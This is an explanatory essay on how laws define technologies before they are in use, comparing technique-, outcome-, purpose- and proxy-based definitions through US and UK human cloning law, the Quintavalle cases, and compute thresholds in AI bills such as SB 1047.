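# Banning a technology by technique or by outcome: definitions in cloning, GMO and AI law

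## What a legal definition must do before a technology is in use

An anticipatory law restricts a technology before it is in general use. Bans on human cloning are the best-known example. After Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal, many countries banned the cloning of people, which nobody had done. The European Union legislated on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in 1990, before European farmers grew them commercially. More recently, governments have written rules for artificial intelligence (AI) models larger than any that existed at the time.

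A law that restricts a technology before it is in use has to state what it covers. Its drafters can name a technique, describe a result, state a purpose, or choose a measurable quantity as a proxy for one of these. When methods change and the wording does not, the law may fail to cover what its drafters feared or restrict things that never worried them.

In *Structuring Techlaw*, the law professors Crootof and Ard class laws passed before a technology is in use as a precautionary approach, which can be a ban, a moratorium, or a requirement that the technology's proponents show it is safe enough. They argue that new regulation can do only so much once engineers have settled on a design and the public has got used to the technology. An early restriction keeps those choices open and allows time for study, but its drafters must describe something they have hardly seen.

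### Why the wording carries more weight

A loosely worded law about dogs does little harm because people agree on what a dog is, courts can compare a new case with earlier ones, and a judge in doubt can look at the animal. When a law covers a technology that is not yet in use, people have only its wording to tell them whether it applies. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI on how statutes might define the most advanced AI models, lists the harms of a vague definition: some companies do more than the rule requires, others break it unintentionally, and courts have to settle many disputes about its scope.

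Expert advice is of limited help because experts know the methods of their own day. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) predicted that anyone who tried to clone a human at that time would follow the general scheme that had worked on other animals. In that scheme, called nuclear transfer, a scientist puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. This was a sensible forecast for the near future, but a legislator who relied on it would have considered only one technique.

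Careful drafting can fix some vagueness. In the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park, a car is plainly a vehicle and a roller skate may or may not be, but the drafter can add a list. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann pointed out that the world can always change in a way that leaves even the most careful wording unclear. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the Australian legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007) argues that unforeseen technology produces uncertainty of Waismann's kind. For example, before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother. Afterwards these could be two women, so a custody rule that referred to "the mother" no longer gave a clear answer, which nobody drafting it in 1800 could have foreseen.

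Judges can often fill a gap in an ordinary civil rule, but they may have to leave a gap in a criminal ban for the legislature. Crootof and Ard point to the American rule of lenity, under which a court may impose criminal liability only where the law is clear, and to the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, which forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

### Four kinds of definition

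A technique-based definition ("process-based" in GMO law) classifies a thing by how people make it. For example, a law might say, "No one may transfer the nucleus of a body cell into a human egg." An outcome-based definition ("product-based" in GMO law) classifies a thing by what it is or can do, such as a child with the same genes as another person, a plant that survives a weedkiller, or a car that stops within a set distance.

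A purpose-based definition depends on what someone designs or intends a thing to do. American rules on human experiments, for instance, define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The National Research Council panel saw that a would-be cloner might use this wording to claim that the work was "innovative therapy" and therefore outside the rules. The panel thought the claim was mistaken, since any such attempt would also test a technique never tried in humans.

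A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the property lawmakers care about. Crootof and Ard cite a noise ordinance that forbids sound above 50 decibels between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., with decibels as a proxy for disturbance. In AI rules the usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a proxy for the model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions with proxies stacked like this are especially likely to drift from their original purpose.

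### Under-inclusion and over-inclusion

Relative to its goal, a law is under-inclusive when it misses cases its makers meant to cover, and over-inclusive when it covers cases they did not mean to cover. If the goal of "no vehicles in the park" is quiet, the rule is under-inclusive because it doesn't cover low-flying aircraft, and over-inclusive because it keeps out silent vehicles. Bennett Moses observes that lawmakers often knowingly accept some mismatch because they want a rule that people can understand and apply, or because a compromise required it.

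New technology adds to the mismatch between a rule and its purpose, without anyone having chosen it. She imagines a silent, clean "bubble car" that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, and a noisy, dirty "hover car" that flies above the park. The old rule against vehicles in the park, with its wording unchanged, keeps out the bubble car and may well let in the hover car.

When technology changes, a legal definition can turn out to cover too little or too much. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 so that copyright owners would be paid for digital copying, which then meant digital tape. Copying moved to the internet, and the act did not cover most of it. Crootof and Ard note that New York law, by contrast, has continued to require an operator's seat in public passenger lifts, even though lifts no longer need operators. A new technology can even make a rule defeat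 its own purpose. To protect open grazing, some American states let farmers claim for damage by roaming cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. Barbed wire then made fencing cheap, and the open range was closed under those same statutes.

### "And", "or" and "any way other than"

Most definitions join several tests, and the joining word can matter as much as the tests. Let A be the set of cases that meet one test and B the set that meets another. A law that requires A and B covers only their overlap. A law that requires A or B covers everything in either. In set notation:

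A ∩ B ⊆ A ⊆ A ∪ B

Adding a test to a ban's definition with "and" may stop the ban from covering too much, but it can't extend the ban to anything the definition missed. Adding a test with "or" may do that, but it risks making the ban too broad. The effects are reversed in an exemption, where each extra condition joined by "and" narrows the exemption and so widens the ban.

The May draft of California's AI bill SB 1047 covered models above a compute threshold or with comparable performance. The final version, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models above both the compute threshold and a training cost of $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this as a switch from guarding against covering too few models to guarding against covering too many.

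Drafters can also define by exclusion, as in "an embryo created in any way other than fertilisation". Such a definition covers future methods, including ones nobody has thought of, until a legislature exempts them, whereas a list of named methods covers a new one only after a legislature adds it. The drawback is that the definition's scope depends on the meaning of the excluded word, here "fertilisation".

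### Four clauses, four methods

Suppose a legislature wants to stop anyone from deliberately making a child with the same genes as another person. It might consider four clauses:

- the technique clause: no one may create a child by nuclear transfer;
- the copy clause: no one may create a child who is a genetic copy of another person;
- the combined clause: no one may create, by nuclear transfer, a child who is a genetic copy of another person;
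- the exclusion clause: no one may create a child from an embryo made in any way other than fertilisation (the British Parliament chose a form of this in 2001).

Four methods test these legal definitions. In nuclear transfer, an egg receives the nucleus of a body cell, and an electrical or chemical stimulus makes it start dividing like a fertilised egg. The embryo has the nuclear DNA of the body-cell donor and a small amount of DNA from the egg's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy.

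Embryo splitting divides an ordinary embryo of a few cells, and each part grows into a whole embryo, as happens naturally with identical twins. The twins are copies of each other, not of either parent. But if a clinic froze one embryo and implanted it years after the other, the younger twin would be born a copy of a living child.

Researchers can also reprogram an adult cell, such as a skin cell, to a state like that of early embryonic cells. Groups of these cells can organise themselves into structures that resemble embryos. If one of these structures could develop to birth, the child would have all the donor's DNA, including the mitochondrial DNA, and no egg would have been used.

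Lab-grown eggs and sperm also start as reprogrammed cells, and in mice they have produced live pups. In principle, one person could supply both the egg and the sperm. The child would have a single genetic parent but would not be a copy, because each egg and each sperm carries a random half of the parent's genes. Where the parent has two different versions of a gene, the child has an equal chance of inheriting both versions or two copies of the same one.

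| Clause | Nuclear transfer | Embryo splitting | Embryo from reprogrammed cells | Lab-grown egg and sperm of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Covers | Misses | Misses | Does not cover |
| Copy | Covers, if "copy" allows for different mitochondrial DNA | Covers, if the twin embryo counts as "another person" | Covers | Does not cover |
| Combined | Covers, with the same doubt about "copy" | Misses | Misses | Does not cover |
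| Exclusion | Covers | Probably misses: the embryo began with fertilisation | Covers, if the structure counts as an "embryo" | Does not cover: fertilisation took place |

The technique clause covers only the method its drafters knew. The copy clause works best in theory, but a defence lawyer could argue that even a child of nuclear transfer is not an exact copy, since its mitochondrial DNA differs from the donor's. The combined clause is as narrow as the technique clause and as uncertain as the copy clause. Only the exclusion clause covers reprogrammed cells without any argument about what counts as a copy, even if its drafters had never heard of such cells.

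None of the four clauses bans creating a child with only one genetic parent. That is correct if the legislature wanted only to prevent copying, but it is a gap if the legislature also wanted every child to have two genetic parents. Nobody could tell from the text alone which the legislature intended.

Definitions that cover too much are harder to spot in the table, because the extra cases they cover are not listed there. The exclusion clause would also cover a child who developed from an unfertilised egg that a chemical had prompted to divide, even though that child would not be a copy of anyone. A technique clause worded loosely to cover moving "a nucleus" into an egg would also cover a treatment for mitochondrial disease in which doctors move the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg.

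### The dispute over technology-neutral laws

Many lawyers think statutes should refer to effects and functions rather than name technologies. American copyright law, for example, refers to copies made "by any method now known or later developed". The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC 2014) recommended the same approach for surveillance law so that it could more readily apply to emerging devices, but it also listed the types of device the law should cover at a minimum.

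Bennett Moses accepts that neutral wording can treat existing technologies fairly, but doubts that it can do the same for unknown ones. In her example, a law that requires anti-lock brakes favours one product. A law that requires a car to stop within a set distance on a wet road is fair to every kind of brake, but a future car that protected people by bouncing off them would fail the test. The drafter can keep making the goal more general, but the most general version, "All must act so as to preserve human life", would give a car maker no guidance. She advises drafting at the highest level of generality at which the law still works in practice.

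Sometimes a law has to be specific to a technology. When Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927, the only way to prevent interference was to give each station its own frequency, so a technology-neutral law could not have prevented it. Birnhack (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, argues that even a law that names no technology assumes a particular one, and that new technologies expose this assumption.

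Bennett Moses therefore looks beyond the statute's text and argues that the legal system as a whole should be neutral. Legislatures can set broad goals and leave the details to expert agencies, which can usually amend a rule faster. Judges can use purposive interpretation, reading a statute in light of its aim when its drafters did not foresee the case. Law reform bodies can watch for places where the law does not fit a new technology. Judges can do less under a criminal ban, for the reasons already given.

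In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (Texas Law Review, 2010), the American privacy law scholar Paul Ohm disputes three arguments for technology-neutral statutes. The first is that they provide consistency, but Ohm replies that different technologies sometimes deserve different treatment. The second is that they avoid under-inclusion, but he objects that they do so by allowing over-inclusion. The third is that they spare a slow legislature from constant updating, which he argues means less oversight of the executive in surveillance. A statute that names a technology has a built-in "technology sunset" because it stops applying when the technology falls out of use, and the government then has to return to Congress.

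Ohm's argument is about surveillance and applies poorly to bans. An agency whose powers have lapsed has a motive to ask for new ones, but a laboratory whose new method falls outside a ban has no reason to ask anybody, so the legislature must discover the gap for itself. Crootof and Ard do find a wider use for the idea, since a law written on poor information may do less damage if it does not last. They add that neutral wording gives judges, prosecutors and the regulated companies the power to settle future cases, which specific wording keeps with the lawmaker.

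A more radical position is that lawmakers should mostly leave new technologies alone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that special statutes turn out "bespoke but brittle" and that the general tools of the common law are the most powerful available. Those tools work well for many products, but a lawsuit for damages generally follows an injury, and supporters of a cloning ban want to prevent even the first cloning.

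Economists of law have also asked how precise a law should be. They call a law a rule if it fixes its content in advance ("no faster than 90 kilometres an hour") and a standard if it leaves the content to whoever judges the act afterwards ("at a reasonable speed"). This choice is separate from the choice between neutral and specific wording. Crootof and Ard give the example of a town that told leaf blower users to "exercise courtesy", which is a standard for one technology. The 50-decibel limit is a rule that doesn't name any technology.

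Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), treated the choice of how precise to make a law as a matter of keeping total costs down. Precise rules are expensive to negotiate, fit some cases badly and go out of date sooner, but people can predict what they require and courts can apply them cheaply. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), focused on how often a law applies. Lawmakers have to work out a rule's content only once, however often it applies, so rules suit common situations and standards suit rare ones. Kaplow also argued that rules need not fit badly, because a sufficiently complicated rule can follow its goal as closely as a standard does.

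By this reasoning, a law written before a technology is in use seems to call for a standard rather than a rule, because the act it forbids may never happen and nobody yet knows enough to write a good rule. But courts give a standard much of its content by deciding cases, and there are none yet. Criminal law is also supposed to define an offence before anyone commits it.

### Certainty, checking in advance, fit and durability

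Drafters want a definition that makes clear what it covers, that officials can check against before the harm occurs, that fits the harm, and that lasts. A definition based on technique does well on the first two criteria. For example, an inspector can see whether a laboratory is moving nuclei into eggs long before any birth. But such a definition fits the harm only as long as that technique is the only way to cause the harm.

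Definitions based on outcomes fit the danger better and last longer than definitions based on technique, but they are harder to apply before a technology is in use. Proof that a child would be a genetic copy, for example, may come only once an embryo exists to test. Similarly, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that AI developers can estimate training compute before they begin but generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it. A proxy such as training compute therefore lets a regulator act early, as long as it continues to track the danger. Definitions based on purpose can outlast any particular method and apply from the first day of a project, but the best evidence of purpose usually comes from the person under investigation.

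## Cloning laws that name a technique, and how British law was repaired

On 24 February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly, the only lamb from 277 attempts at nuclear transfer. Before that, people who wrote rules about embryos often used "cloning" to mean something other than nuclear transfer. In 1994 an expert panel advised the US National Institutes of Health on embryo research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006), a briefing for members of Congress, the types of cloning it set aside for further review were two ways of splitting an embryo.

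After Dolly, American legislators wrote nuclear transfer into their definitions, and most of them left splitting out.

### American state laws

California banned human cloning in 1997. The *Appendix* on state cloning laws in The New Atlantis, an American journal that opposes cloning embryos for research, quotes the law's definition. It applied to anyone who moved the nucleus of a human cell into "a human egg cell" without a nucleus in order to start a pregnancy. In 1998 the Massachusetts company Advanced Cell Technology announced that it had put a human nucleus into a cow's egg. The Californian definition did not cover cow eggs, and the legislature added nonhuman eggs in 2002.

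Arkansas wrote a longer definition in 2003. To count as cloning there, a procedure has to satisfy all of the elements below.

| Element of the Arkansas definition | Methods that fall outside it |
|---|---|
| "human asexual reproduction" | Fertilising a lab-grown egg with lab-grown sperm, even if both come from one person |
| Uses genetic material from human "somatic cells", meaning body cells | Arguably, using a nucleus from a very early embryo, whose cells have not yet specialised |
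| Introduces that material into an egg, "fertilized or unfertilized" | Splitting an embryo; growing an embryo from reprogrammed cells |
| The egg's own nuclear material "has been removed or inactivated" | Arguably, putting in the new nucleus first and taking out the egg's own afterwards |
| Produces "a living organism, at any stage of development" | None of the methods above, if the result is an embryo |
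| The organism is "genetically virtually identical" to a person living or dead | Cloning from a cell whose genes the laboratory has heavily edited |

The drafters had clearly considered how nuclear transfer might vary. "Virtually" accounts for the small amount of mitochondrial DNA that comes from the egg. "Or inactivated" covers a laboratory that destroys the egg's nucleus with radiation and leaves it in place. North Dakota's law, passed the same year, also allows for the steps to happen in either order, since it refers to a nucleus that "has been or will be" removed. But these refinements only cover variations of nuclear transfer, not other techniques.

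The weakest element of the Arkansas definition is its requirement of an egg. In 2006, three years after the law, the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka announced the first reprogrammed body cells, from mice. In 2009 Chinese researchers produced live mice from such cells by injecting them into a host embryo that could form a placenta but contributed almost nothing to the animal's body. They did not move a nucleus into an emptied egg, so the Arkansas definition would not cover the same procedure with human cells, even though the child would be a copy of whoever supplied them.

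Rhode Island's law, first passed in 1998, forbade anyone to use nuclear transfer to start a human pregnancy. It defined nuclear transfer as moving the nucleus of a human body cell into an egg whose nucleus had been removed. It also forbade anyone to create genetically identical people by dividing an embryo. This second ban closes the gap for splitting by adding another technique to the list, but the list still does not include the mouse method of 2009. The definition of nuclear transfer has no equivalent of "virtually identical", so a laboratory could not get round it by editing the donor's genes. But it also lacks the words "or inactivated", so a laboratory could argue that an egg with a destroyed nucleus still inside it did not count.

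Without the requirement of identity, a definition of cloning can cover embryos that are not clones. Michigan's law of 1998 defines cloning as using nuclear transfer technology "to produce a human embryo", whether or not the embryo is a copy of anyone. In 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into emptied human eggs, got the eggs to discard about half of the chromosomes, and fertilised them with sperm. They hope eventually to help women who have no usable eggs. An embryo made this way has two genetic parents, yet the Michigan definition appears to cover it. Arkansas's definition would exclude it, both because the reproduction is sexual and because the embryo is not a copy.

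Other states stopped describing cloning and described fertilisation instead. Missouri's voters amended the state constitution in 2006 to forbid anyone to implant "anything other than the product of fertilization" of a woman's egg by a man's sperm. Illinois used almost the same words in 2008, and in 2010 Arizona banned creating a human embryo in a laboratory by any means other than fertilisation. Oklahoma, however, went back to describing nuclear transfer in 2009.

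### Federal bills that never became law

Congress considered bans on human cloning for a decade and enacted none of them. The bill that got furthest came from Dave Weldon, a Republican congressman from Florida. The House passed it in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never did. Its definition of cloning was almost word for word the one that Arkansas adopted. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the bill banned nuclear transfer for medical research as well as for reproduction, and banned importing any product of a cloned embryo. The penalties were up to ten years in prison and a civil fine of at least $1 million.

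Senators Dianne Feinstein and Orrin Hatch backed the main rival to Weldon's bill. Their bill let scientists make cloned embryos for research but made it a crime to implant the product of nuclear transfer in a uterus or anything that functions as one. The prison term was the same in both bills.

The two camps agreed that nobody should clone a child. They disagreed about research, and each side preferred no law to the other side's law. Few people argued about the definition, because both bills relied on nuclear transfer. Feinstein's bill banned implanting a cloned embryo rather than creating one, but it covered the same class of embryos. Neither bill would have covered a split embryo or one grown from reprogrammed cells. Missouri's amendment shows how little rewording a broader definition would have needed. Like Feinstein's bill, it forbids implantation, but it applies to everything except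 the product of fertilisation.

In place of a ban, the United States had two partial substitutes. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to researchers in 2001 that drug and public health statutes already gave it authority over any attempt to clone a person. The Congressional Research Service notes that some legal scholars found little basis for treating a cloned embryo as a drug. Since 1996, Congress had also attached a rider to its annual spending laws that bars the health department from funding research that creates or destroys embryos. In its 2006 form, the rider covers organisms derived by "fertilization, parthenogenesis, cloning, or any other means" from human eggs, sperm or ordinary body cells. (Parthenogenesis means prompting an egg to develop without sperm.) This was the most open-ended definition in federal law, but it restricted only public money and did not bind private clinics.

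None of these American definitions led to a court case over a new cloning method. In Britain one did.

### Two clauses in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990

The British Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, twelve years after the birth of the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation. The Act made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and it set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to grant licences. It also banned some activities even for licence holders.

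Two clauses of the Act mattered for cloning. Section 1(1) defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete" and included an egg in the process of fertilisation. Section 3(3)(d) banned cloning, or at least the form that the Act's drafters foresaw, by providing that no licence could authorise "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from a person or another embryo. The drafters may have pictured an embryo receiving the nucleus because mouse experiments in the early 1980s had moved nuclei between newly fertilised eggs.

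The Roslin team used an unfertilised egg, so a literal reader could conclude that neither clause covered the same procedure in humans. On that reading, the result was not an "embryo" because fertilisation never took place, so nobody needed a licence to make it. The egg that received the nucleus was not an embryo either, so the ban did not apply. *Never mind the law on cloning*, an article from the British genetics and fertility charity Progress Educational Trust, describes section 3(3)(d) as a paragraph designed to outlaw human cloning that, strictly speaking, did not cover it.

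For four years officials acted as if the Act covered nuclear transfer. The HFEA announced soon after Dolly that human cloning needed a licence and that it would not grant one for treatment. In 2000 the Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, published a report on stem cells that assumed the Act applied. Ministers had taken legal advice, which the health minister later described to the House of Lords (Hansard, 2001). The advisers accepted that nuclear transfer did not involve fertilisation, but expected a court to interpret the Act by its purpose rather than its wording.

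Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the Pro-Life Alliance, asked the High Court to declare that the Act did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer. *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning and statutory interpretation*, an article for law teachers, points out that the group opposed both cloning and research that destroys embryos. If the court agreed that cloning was unregulated, the government would have to go back to Parliament, where the group could press for a complete ban. The group also argued that if the Act did cover cloned embryos, section 3(3)(d) prohibited making them.

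### Nineteen days in 2001

On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane agreed with Quintavalle. The High Court's ruling, *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, treated fertilisation as a precondition for the Act to apply, so an organism made without it could not be an embryo "where fertilisation is complete".

After the judgment, cloned human embryos had less legal protection in Britain than ordinary ones. Anyone could legally make a cloned embryo without a licence and put it in a woman or an animal. The government appealed and, without waiting for the result, introduced an emergency bill. The House of Lords debated it on 26 November, and the Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment.

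The Act's main clause made it an offence to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", with a maximum sentence of ten years. The clause defines the embryo by exclusion and does not mention nuclei or eggs. The drafters avoided describing a technique, having just seen an earlier description fail.

The bill's ban was narrow. During the later stages of the debate, one peer complained that it would ban placing a cloned embryo in a woman but leave people free to produce one (Hansard, 2001). The same peer warned that a further appeal might take nine to twelve months, during which many feared what would-be cloners might do. Someone could legally have made cloned embryos in London that December and taken them abroad to implant.

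The 2001 Act's narrowness also explains why it passed so quickly. Like Feinstein's bill, it banned implantation and left research alone, so members of Parliament who disagreed about research could all vote for it. American legislators had the same option for ten years and did not take it. British ministers also had a parliamentary majority, and a court had just told them that there was no law at all.

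### How the higher courts read the embryo definition

The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court on 18 January 2002. A minister told the Commons, in a written answer in Hansard (2002), that the ruling was unanimous and put cloned embryos back under the HFEA. They had been outside its control for 64 days. In *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, the appeal judges accepted that they were giving the words a "strained" construction, but held that a court may do this when necessary to carry out what Parliament evidently intended.

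The Pro-Life Alliance took the case to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. On 13 March 2003 five judges rejected its appeal in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, relied less on a strained reading of the statute and more on the purpose of the disputed words.

He began by arguing that Parliament passes a statute to make some change or deal with some problem, so a judge should read a difficult phrase in the context of the whole Act, and the Act in the context of the events that led to it. If courts read only the literal words, he said, drafters would have to provide for every contingency, and statutes would still fail to achieve their purpose.

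Bingham then considered why Parliament had passed the 1990 Act. In vitro fertilisation had made it possible to create live human embryos outside the body, and Parliament wanted to regulate them. He concluded that the Act was about such embryos, not how they were made. In 1990 fertilisation was the only way human embryos had been made, so Parliament had no reason to distinguish between fertilised and unfertilised ones.

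Bingham read the words "where fertilisation is complete" as fixing when an embryo made by fertilisation comes under the main definition, not as making fertilisation a condition for every embryo. Fertilisation takes many hours, so the Act had to specify when an egg becomes an embryo. It treated fertilisation as complete when two cells appear.

Bingham decided whether the 1990 Act could cover something Parliament had not foreseen by applying a test from Lord Wilberforce's dissent in a 1981 case about whether nurses could carry out a new drug-based method of abortion. Under that test, a new set of facts may come within an Act if it is of the same kind as the facts Parliament dealt with, or if the Act has a clear purpose that a court can fulfil only by extending it. Judges should be slower to extend a statute that Parliament meant to be restrictive, and much slower if the new subject differs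 in kind from the old one. They may not fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done had it known. Wilberforce would not have extended the abortion law to the nurses, but Bingham relied on his test to extend the 1990 Act.

Cloned embryos passed the test because an embryo made by nuclear transfer is very similar to one made by fertilisation, and either might grow into a child if placed in a womb. Exempting one sort would defeat the purpose of bringing laboratory embryos under control. Bingham illustrated the test's outer limit with an old statute about dogs, which a court could apply to an animal that people regard as a dog now but did not when Parliament passed the Act, but could never apply to cats.

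### Why the cloning ban did not stretch

After losing on the definition, the Pro-Life Alliance fell back on the argument that if the judges read the Act by its purpose, they could read section 3(3)(d) the same way, and its purpose was to stop cloning. The Lords refused, and held that the HFEA could license nuclear transfer.

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two clauses. "Where fertilisation is complete" can also be read as referring to a point in time, but "a cell of an embryo" cannot be read to include an unfertilised egg. The Act regulated eggs and sperm separately from embryos, and treated an egg as an embryo only once fertilisation had begun. A court would have had to replace "embryo" with "egg" to apply the ban to Dolly's method.

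The consequences differed as well. If the courts had not stretched the definition, nobody would have controlled cloned embryos, which would have defeated the purpose of the Act. Once they had stretched it, the Act could serve its purpose without a wider ban, because anyone who wanted to make a cloned embryo needed a licence, which the HFEA could refuse. The ban also carried a harsher penalty, with up to ten years in prison for doing something that no licence could authorise, compared with two years for creating an embryo without a licence.

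Critics attacked both halves of the decision. *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, a commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust, dismissed as "complete rubbish" the premise that Parliament in 1990 did not know that an embryo could exist without fertilisation. The complaint has some merit. Biologists had cloned frogs by putting nuclei into unfertilised eggs since the 1950s. In 1986 the embryologist Steen Willadsen, working in Cambridge, reported cloning sheep by fusing cells from early embryos with unfertilised eggs whose chromosomes he had removed. The drafters of section 3(3)(d) missed that, four years before the Act, the most advanced mammal experiments already used an egg as the receiving cell.

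This weakens Bingham's account of the history more than his conclusion. Even if some members of Parliament knew about Willadsen's sheep, it is hard to believe they meant to regulate ordinary embryos strictly and leave cloned ones unregulated.

The other criticism, that Parliament had meant to ban cloning altogether, is harder to answer. The Act included a clause against cloning, yet the decision made the Act a basis for licensing it. Critics could ask why, if the Act's purpose could override the word "fertilisation", it could not also override the word "embryo". The best reply is that Parliament had not banned everything that people called cloning. Embryo splitting was well known in 1990, but the Act did not ban it and left the HFEA to decide whether to allow it. Parliament may therefore have intended to prohibit one technique and leave the other to the regulator. But this is an inference,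 and the clause's supporters in 1990 would probably have been surprised to learn that it did not cover the technique used to create Dolly.

Scholars also disagree about what the court was doing when it extended the definition. *Applying Laws Across Time*, a 2024 article on how old statutes apply to new facts, argues that cloned embryos clearly fell outside any possible meaning of the words. On this view, the Lords applied the Act beyond its meaning to serve its purpose, rather than discovering a better meaning, and the result depends on judges having the authority to do that. *Cell phoney*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, observes that the case drew the courts into settling basic ethical dilemmas through litigation.

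In practice, the decision confirmed what officials had already assumed. In August 2004 the HFEA licensed a team at the University of Newcastle to do cloning research, and in May 2005 the team announced that it had cloned a human embryo. If the Lords had also read section 3(3)(d) broadly, that work would have been a crime.

### The "always speaking" doctrine and criminal law

Lord Steyn, another of the five judges, relied on the English courts' presumption that a statute is "always speaking", which means that they apply it to the world as it is now and not only to the world of the year in which Parliament passed it. He allowed for exceptional statutes that deal only with a particular problem of their time. Bingham saw no conflict between this presumption and the older rule that words keep the meaning they had when Parliament used them. In a 1974 case, for example, a judge had to decide whether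 a tape recording was a "document" under the rules of court. The word still meant a thing that provides information, which includes a tape recording.

The doctrine has another limit. A court must look at the other rules that surround a provision before it brings the provision up to date. Lord Burrows, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gave an example in a speech (Burrows, 2025). British law charged no value added tax on newspapers, and the publisher News Corp argued that this should include digital editions. The Supreme Court disagreed because EU law constrained how far a court could extend the exemption.

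The doctrine also applies to criminal statutes. In 1997 the House of Lords applied an 1861 Act on violent offences to a man who made silent telephone calls, and accepted that "bodily harm" could include psychiatric illness. Updating can also narrow a crime. In the High Court case *R (Smeaton) v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), an anti-abortion group argued that selling the morning-after pill broke the 1861 Act's ban on procuring a "miscarriage". Mr Justice Munby gave the word its present-day meaning, the loss of a pregnancy after the embryo has implanted, and found no crime.

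Still, judges have less room to interpret a statute in a criminal case. English courts apply a presumption much like the American rule of lenity, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires that a person could have foreseen that an act was a crime. The 1861 cases met this standard because the words "harm" and "miscarriage" were broad enough. Section 3(3)(d) precisely described a laboratory procedure, which left judges little room to update its meaning.

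*Quintavalle* partly avoided the difficulty because nobody was on trial. The Pro-Life Alliance had asked for a declaration about the law. But by widening the definition of "embryo", the Lords also widened the offence of creating one without a licence. A scientist who had made a cloned embryo in December 2001, relying on the High Court's ruling, would technically have committed an offence, because the later decisions declared what the law had been all along. A jury trial on those facts would have been a much harder test of purposive interpretation than the actual case.

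### The 2008 rewrite

Parliament replaced the definition of an embryo through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008. According to the Act's official notes, the change makes the law apply to all live human embryos "regardless of the manner of their creation". An embryo is now "a live human embryo", and the term includes an egg that is undergoing fertilisation or "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". The statute no longer specifies what makes something an embryo. This omission made no difference for nuclear transfer, but it matters for embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells without an egg.

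The same Act repealed section 3(3)(d) and the emergency law of 2001 and replaced them with a rule that only a "permitted embryo" may be put in a woman. *The Evolution of Legislation in the Field of Medically Assisted Reproduction*, a survey of European laws, quotes the conditions. The egg must come from a woman's ovaries and the sperm from a man's testes, both with unaltered nuclear and mitochondrial DNA. The embryo must result from fertilising such an egg with such sperm, and must have unaltered DNA and no added cells.

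A doctor therefore has to show that an embryo is a permitted kind, and every other kind is forbidden. The scheme covers more than the 2001 Act, which would have let a doctor implant an embryo made from a lab-grown egg and lab-grown sperm. That is illegal under the 2008 Act, because those cells do not come from ovaries and testes. The scheme probably still allows a doctor to implant a split embryo, since both halves descend from a permitted egg and sperm, so only the HFEA's licensing policy prevents this. The prohibition also applies only to "an embryo". As *Regulating embryo models in the UK* points out, it would not cover an embryo model that is not legally an embryo.

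The repair took a long time by one measure and very little by another.

| Step | Date | Time since the announcement of Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| High Court rules that cloned embryos are outside the 1990 Act | 15 November 2001 | 4 years 9 months |
| Emergency Act bans implanting them | 4 December 2001 | 4 years 9 months |
| Court of Appeal brings them back under the 1990 Act | 18 January 2002 | 4 years 11 months |
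| House of Lords confirms this | 13 March 2003 | 6 years 1 month |
| Parliament passes the new definition | 13 November 2008 | 11 years 9 months |
| The new definition takes effect | 1 October 2009 | 12 years 7 months |

Scientists and regulators had a settled answer about six years after Dolly, but it took more than twelve years to get a statute whose words matched it. For most of the first five years, the law had a gap that nobody with an interest in closing it had tested. The law took 17 years to settle if one counts from Willadsen's sheep, which already showed that the ban described the wrong receiving cell. The emergency Act took less than three weeks, but only because a lawsuit had made the gap impossible to ignore.

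### Mitochondrial donation

The permitted-embryo scheme was strict enough to forbid treatments that Parliament might want. Some women carry faulty mitochondria and risk passing a severe, sometimes fatal disease to their children. By 2008 researchers hoped to prevent this by combining the parents' nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg, but an embryo made that way would not have been a permitted embryo.

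Parliament dealt with this in advance in the 2008 Act, which let ministers make regulations that treat an egg or embryo as permitted even though it has undergone a specified process, provided that the process is designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease. *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity*, a legal article on these treatments, traces this power back through the 2001 Act to the scare over Dolly's method. Both houses of Parliament had to approve the regulations, and did so in February 2015. The regulations took effect that October.

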